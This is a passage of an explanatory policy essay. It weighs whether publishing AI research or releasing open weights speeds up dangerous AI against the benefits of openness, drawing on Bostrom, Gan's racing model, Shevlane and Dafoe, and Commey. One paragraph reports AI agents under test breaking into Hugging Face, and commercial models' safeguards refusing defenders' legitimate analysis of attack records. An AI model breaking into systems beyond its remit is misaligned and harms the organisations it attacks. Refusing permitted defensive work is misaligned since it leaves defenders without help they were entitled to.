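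An analyst could try to estimate progress in methods separately, but Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is far too uncertain to reveal even a large slowdown. Secrecy also makes that estimate harder to improve, because it requires knowing how much computation went into each model, which the leading companies often withhold. Stanford HAI takes its computation figures from Epoch AI, which calculates them from a company's hardware or model size where it can and otherwise sometimes infers them from the model's benchmark scores. Using the inferred figures to measure progress in methods is circular, because if better methods raise a model's score, the gain is attributed to extra computation.

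## How can acceleration be weighed against the benefits of openness?

Even if a researcher knew that publishing a paper would bring more capable AI forward by exactly one week, she would still have to decide whether to publish it. The paper might also help people find mistakes, make AI safer or put it to good use, and people disagree about whether getting more capable AI a week earlier is bad at all.

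### The benefits, and how good the evidence is

Outsiders can find mistakes in published work. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper estimated its scaling law in three ways, and the third gave a somewhat different answer from the other two. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's published constants fitted the data badly and that corrected ones agreed with the other two methods. The correction was also useful to anyone planning a large training run, so it may have sped up AI progress a little.

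*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many benefits of releasing weights, including the chance to check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. It acknowledges that outsiders can't repeat the training without the data and code. The paper mostly asserts the benefits without measuring them, and some of its authors work for Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

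*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) explains that safety researchers can test a model with stronger attacks if they have its weights. But other people can use the same weights to make models more capable, so releasing them doesn't necessarily help safety more than capabilities. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests two reasons why openness might help safety more. He argues that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its capabilities, which tests soon reveal. He adds that outsiders have less to gain from a more capable product and may therefore put more of their effort into safety. Both arguments are plausible, but he didn't test either.

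Open weights can also help people defend themselves against cyberattacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Commey cautions that this is a single incident and that nobody has measured how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

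Some people hope that openness will keep a few companies from controlling AI. The leading American laboratories' closed models account for a shrinking share of OpenRouter usage, which is some evidence for this. However, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) warns that a company may open part of its work to strengthen its own technical standards without giving up much power. Most people also can't afford the chips to run the largest open models, so they still depend on somebody who can.

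Openness can also bring useful applications sooner. Tse and colleagues give the examples of organisations that can't send sensitive data elsewhere and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. The strongest quantitative evidence comes from genetics, where diagnostic tests used freely available genes more often than genes controlled by the company Celera.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement but leave out the condition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the arguments after an October 2023 presidential order asked for advice on open models. It concluded that researchers still lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks, and that people therefore tend to rely on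 whichever concern they already prioritized.

### Is faster progress good or bad?

The answer depends partly on whose welfare counts. Bostrom points out that almost 1 percent of the world's people die each year, so if very advanced AI would greatly lengthen lives, someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want it soon. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, getting it sooner matters very little compared with whether humanity survives.

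Even the first view, which counts only people alive now, doesn't always favour speed. If 1 percent of people die each year, about 0.08 percent die each month. Suppose that advanced AI would either prevent all these deaths or kill everybody. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom expects this to hurt safety research, because safety researchers already share most of their work and so gain less from further openness than other AI researchers do. But if advanced AI could protect people from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, getting it sooner would mean fewer years of exposure to those dangers. He considers all these effects fairly weak, because he expects a little more openness to change the speed of AI progress only modestly. He is more concerned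 about competition between developers.

### Bostrom on openness and the freedom to pause

Bostrom doesn't treat openness as a single choice. A developer can be open about some things and secretive about others, and he judges them differently:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Good in the near term, but could intensify competition when advanced AI is close |
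| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Clearly good, unless they reveal too much about other things |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because society can prepare better but developers may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because rivals have more reason to trust one another |

Bostrom expects short-term gains from sharing science and code because any number of people can use an algorithm at once. Over a longer period, the effect depends on whether sharing is required or voluntary. A rule that made every developer share its research might lead them to do less of it, since they would earn less from it. Bostrom thinks a single laboratory that shares voluntarily is more likely to speed up progress, because its choice doesn't reduce its rivals' rewards in the same way. Even if such a rule slowed research slightly, people might be better off, because more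 of them could use the AI that already existed.

The long-term problem with openness is that it can narrow the leading developer's margin. Bostrom imagines that a developer finishes an extremely capable AI and needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. The developer can wait that long and keep its lead if its closest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is two months behind, waiting means losing the lead, possibly to somebody less careful. A developer with a small margin could also lose its lead if the controls make its AI much slower. When many developers are close to the front, at least one of them is also more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

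Today's leads look too short for such a pause. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and the leading closed developers may be even closer to one another. But publication is only one reason the leads are short, so secrecy might not lengthen them enough.

A narrow margin between developers also has an advantage, because it would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom uses a simple model to show why secrecy favours large developers. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes three key ideas, and that a small laboratory has a 10 percent chance of finding each one within a given period. Its chance of finding all three is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. A laboratory ten times as large has a 65 percent chance of finding each idea and a 28 percent chance of finding all three, so it is 276 times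 as likely to succeed. If everyone shares ideas and whoever adds the last one wins, the large laboratory is only about ten times as likely to win.

The model leaves out computing power. If that is the main constraint, sharing ideas gives more influence to whoever can buy the most chips. This seems closer to the current situation, given what a leading AI system costs to train. Bostrom also worries that having many independent developers would make it harder to agree on limits, which could be disastrous if some future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against.

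He suggests that a developer could share its work early and become secretive later. If advanced AI is still far off, today's ideas will have spread by the time it arrives whether or not developers publish them, so openness now does little to reduce the leading developer's eventual lead. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years can't rely on this argument. Keeping the option of secrecy also prevents a developer from credibly promising to share the benefits of advanced AI.

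### What if laboratories shared everything at once?

Openness might instead slow AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model and finds that complete and immediate sharing would make laboratories slow down.

The model covers a "takeoff", the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all three.

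A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk over the whole takeoff. For N competing laboratories the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the rate at which a laboratory discounts later profits, κ is how strongly a head start improves its odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that sets the same pace for everybody has a hurdle of only 0.25 percent, because nobody gains a head start and the rule counts all the danger.

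| Case | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets their pace | 69 months | 6% |

Now suppose that all three laboratories publish every capability finding immediately and work from the same knowledge. None can get ahead, so the second term disappears. Each laboratory's research moves all three forward together, contributing a third of the industry's speed and a third of its danger. The thirds cancel when a laboratory compares speed with danger, so the hurdle falls to r. The laboratories then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it.

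Sharing removes the reason to race only if it is complete and immediate. In the main version of Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If a six-month embargo kept a laboratory six months ahead, its odds would rise by a factor of about 1.57, so it would again have a reason to race. A laboratory that publishes most of its findings but keeps its best one private has the same incentive. Foreign developers could also use the published findings without sharing their own, which Gan's model does not include.

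Partial openness brings back the problem that worried Bostrom, because it narrows the gap between rivals while still rewarding the winner. Announcing progress without explaining how to match it might be worse. In a 2016 version of his paper, Bostrom cites a simple model in which developers who know more about one another's capabilities race harder and are less likely to make AI safe.

Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data. He then chose κ so that the racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. When he lowers the probability of catastrophe in the race to 25 percent, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent. But if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose that split.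 The model is better evidence about what drives a race than about how long one would last.

### Attackers and defenders

Publication can also help people deliberately misuse AI, even if it doesn't speed up the leading developers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they could have found the result themselves or got it from other attackers, or if they can't understand and use it. Those between these extremes gain the most, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the author releases. A new idea helps skilled groups that wouldn't have thought of it, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A paper about defence can help attackers too,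 for example by showing them how to avoid detection.

The same questions apply to defenders, along with some others. How many more people will look for a solution once they know about the problem? Does an effective solution exist? How much would it cost to get everyone to adopt it?

In computer security, the balance usually favours publishing flaws, because a software company can often fix them within weeks and send the fix to its users automatically. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

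Many kinds of AI misuse are more like the lock problem because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which works because people recognise one another by voice. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to monitor private calls, and the software would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once articles had got past their detector, they were harder to detect afterwards unless the developers trained the detector on many of them.

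Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They don't count the general benefits of science, which could still outweigh the harm. Their examples come from 2019 and earlier, and models can now find flaws in software. The balance may be better for software flaws than for fake voices because defenders have an effective fix, though it protects only the people who install it.

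They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same result. They argue that an author who believes this should ask what decision she would want everyone in the field to make.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey applies similar ideas to releasing a finished model's weights. A developer that withholds them delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service might steal or distil a model, while a small hospital's security team probably can't.

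In the model, the chance that a group has found a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where a higher λ means that the group finds one faster. Commey's main example sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year without a release, 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would therefore raise access by 39 percentage points among attackers and 50 among defenders. Casual attackers have hardly any other way to get such a model, so nearly all their access would come from the release.

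Withholding works best when sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute and casual misuse would do a lot of damage. A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it publicly later. The defenders get a real head start only if they put protections in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

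where μ is how fast defenders deploy protections, λ is the rate for sophisticated attackers, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's main values (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), six months gives a 60 percent chance of success. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a whole year gives an 11 percent chance, and waiting longer hardly helps.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31 percent, keeping control of the model in 18 percent, and releasing it with few restrictions in 7 percent. Keeping control was best in 38 percent of the quarter of cases with the most severe casual misuse, but in 2.5 percent of the quarter with the least severe. These percentages aren't the odds that each policy is right, and they depend on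 the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Keeping control was best in 32 percent of cases when Commey used wider ranges and in 8 percent with narrower ones. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, such as how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute.

The model is less informative about papers than about weights. A casual attacker can use downloaded weights but seldom has the skill or money to build a system from a paper, so the best reason for withholding weights is a much weaker reason for withholding a method. The model also leaves out rival developers, who may gain the most from a paper and could use it to build the next generation of systems sooner.

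### A break-even example

Take someone who mainly wants researchers to finish the necessary safety work before AI becomes dangerous. For this person, a publication is good if it saves more time on safety than it takes away by speeding up capabilities:

change in margin = time saved on safety work − time by which dangerous capabilities arrive sooner

Suppose the safety work would take 36 months, and a paper makes it 2 percent faster. The work then takes 36 / 1.02 = 35.3 months, saving about 0.7 months. Suppose the paper also contains a method that cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.2, which was worth 0.8 months of progress in the earlier example.

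| Assumption | Saved on safety | Capabilities sooner | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects last | 0.71 months | 0.80 months | −0.09 months |
| The capability gain mostly fades | 0.71 months | 0.12 months | +0.59 months |
| Both effects mostly fade | 0.12 months | 0.12 months | about zero |

If the acceleration lasts, the paper does slightly more harm than good and would have to speed up safety work by about 2.3 percent to break even. The second row uses the lasting gain of 0.12 months from the same earlier example, in which another team would have published the method six months later. With that gain, the paper is clearly worth publishing.

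Safety results are replaceable too, so the comparison is incomplete if it stops at the second row. If another safety researcher would have found this result six months later, the paper speeds up only six months of safety work and saves 0.12 months, unless other safety research builds on it in the meantime. An author who assumes that rivals would soon have found the method, but that nobody else would have found the safety result, needs a reason for treating the two differently.

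The date when AI becomes dangerous also matters. If it falls within the six months before the other team would have published, the full 0.8 months count against the paper.

The loss in the first row is only about three days, much less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Nobody knows how much safety work is necessary or whether it has a clear end. Some of it may require experiments on more capable models, in which case faster progress would let researchers start sooner. Safety work also helps only if developers use the results. The example leaves out the paper's effect on investment, misuse, the distribution of power and a leader's freedom to pause. It also leaves out the benefit of useful applications arriving earlier, which someone who cares mainly about people alive today would want to count.

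### A checklist for a single publication

Authors should ask these questions about each thing they might release, because the idea, the code and the weights can have very different effects.

On knowledge and tools:

- How much computation would the method save in a large training run, and do the leading developers probably have something as good?
- How soon would somebody else publish it? What would happen if everybody in the same position made the same choice?
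- Who could use it but couldn't have found it? If only followers could, it will probably narrow the leader's margin more than it advances the frontier.
- Does it reveal failed experiments that would save a rival's chips?

On demand:

- Would the result surprise people who approve budgets? A striking demonstration or a reliable forecast can matter more here than a clever method.
- If governments need to know about a dangerous capability, could the authors tell them without publishing a score for developers to compete on?

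On talent:

- Would it teach newcomers something they couldn't easily learn elsewhere? One more ordinary paper hardly changes the supply of researchers, but a good course or a working training program might.

On the benefits:

- Which safety work would go faster, who would do it, and how soon would they have found the result anyway?
- If people could misuse the work, is there an effective defence, and how long would it take to put in place?
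- Who would gain access that they lack now, and could they afford to use it?

On the form of release:

- Would a smaller release keep most of the benefit? A safety researcher may need a description of a failure without the settings that made the model more capable.
- If the authors decide to wait, what would change their minds? Commey suggests reviewing a decision about weights when a comparable foreign model appears, when running costs fall sharply, or when defenders fail to deliver the protections they promised. Authors who wait can still publish later, whereas nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights that others have already copied.
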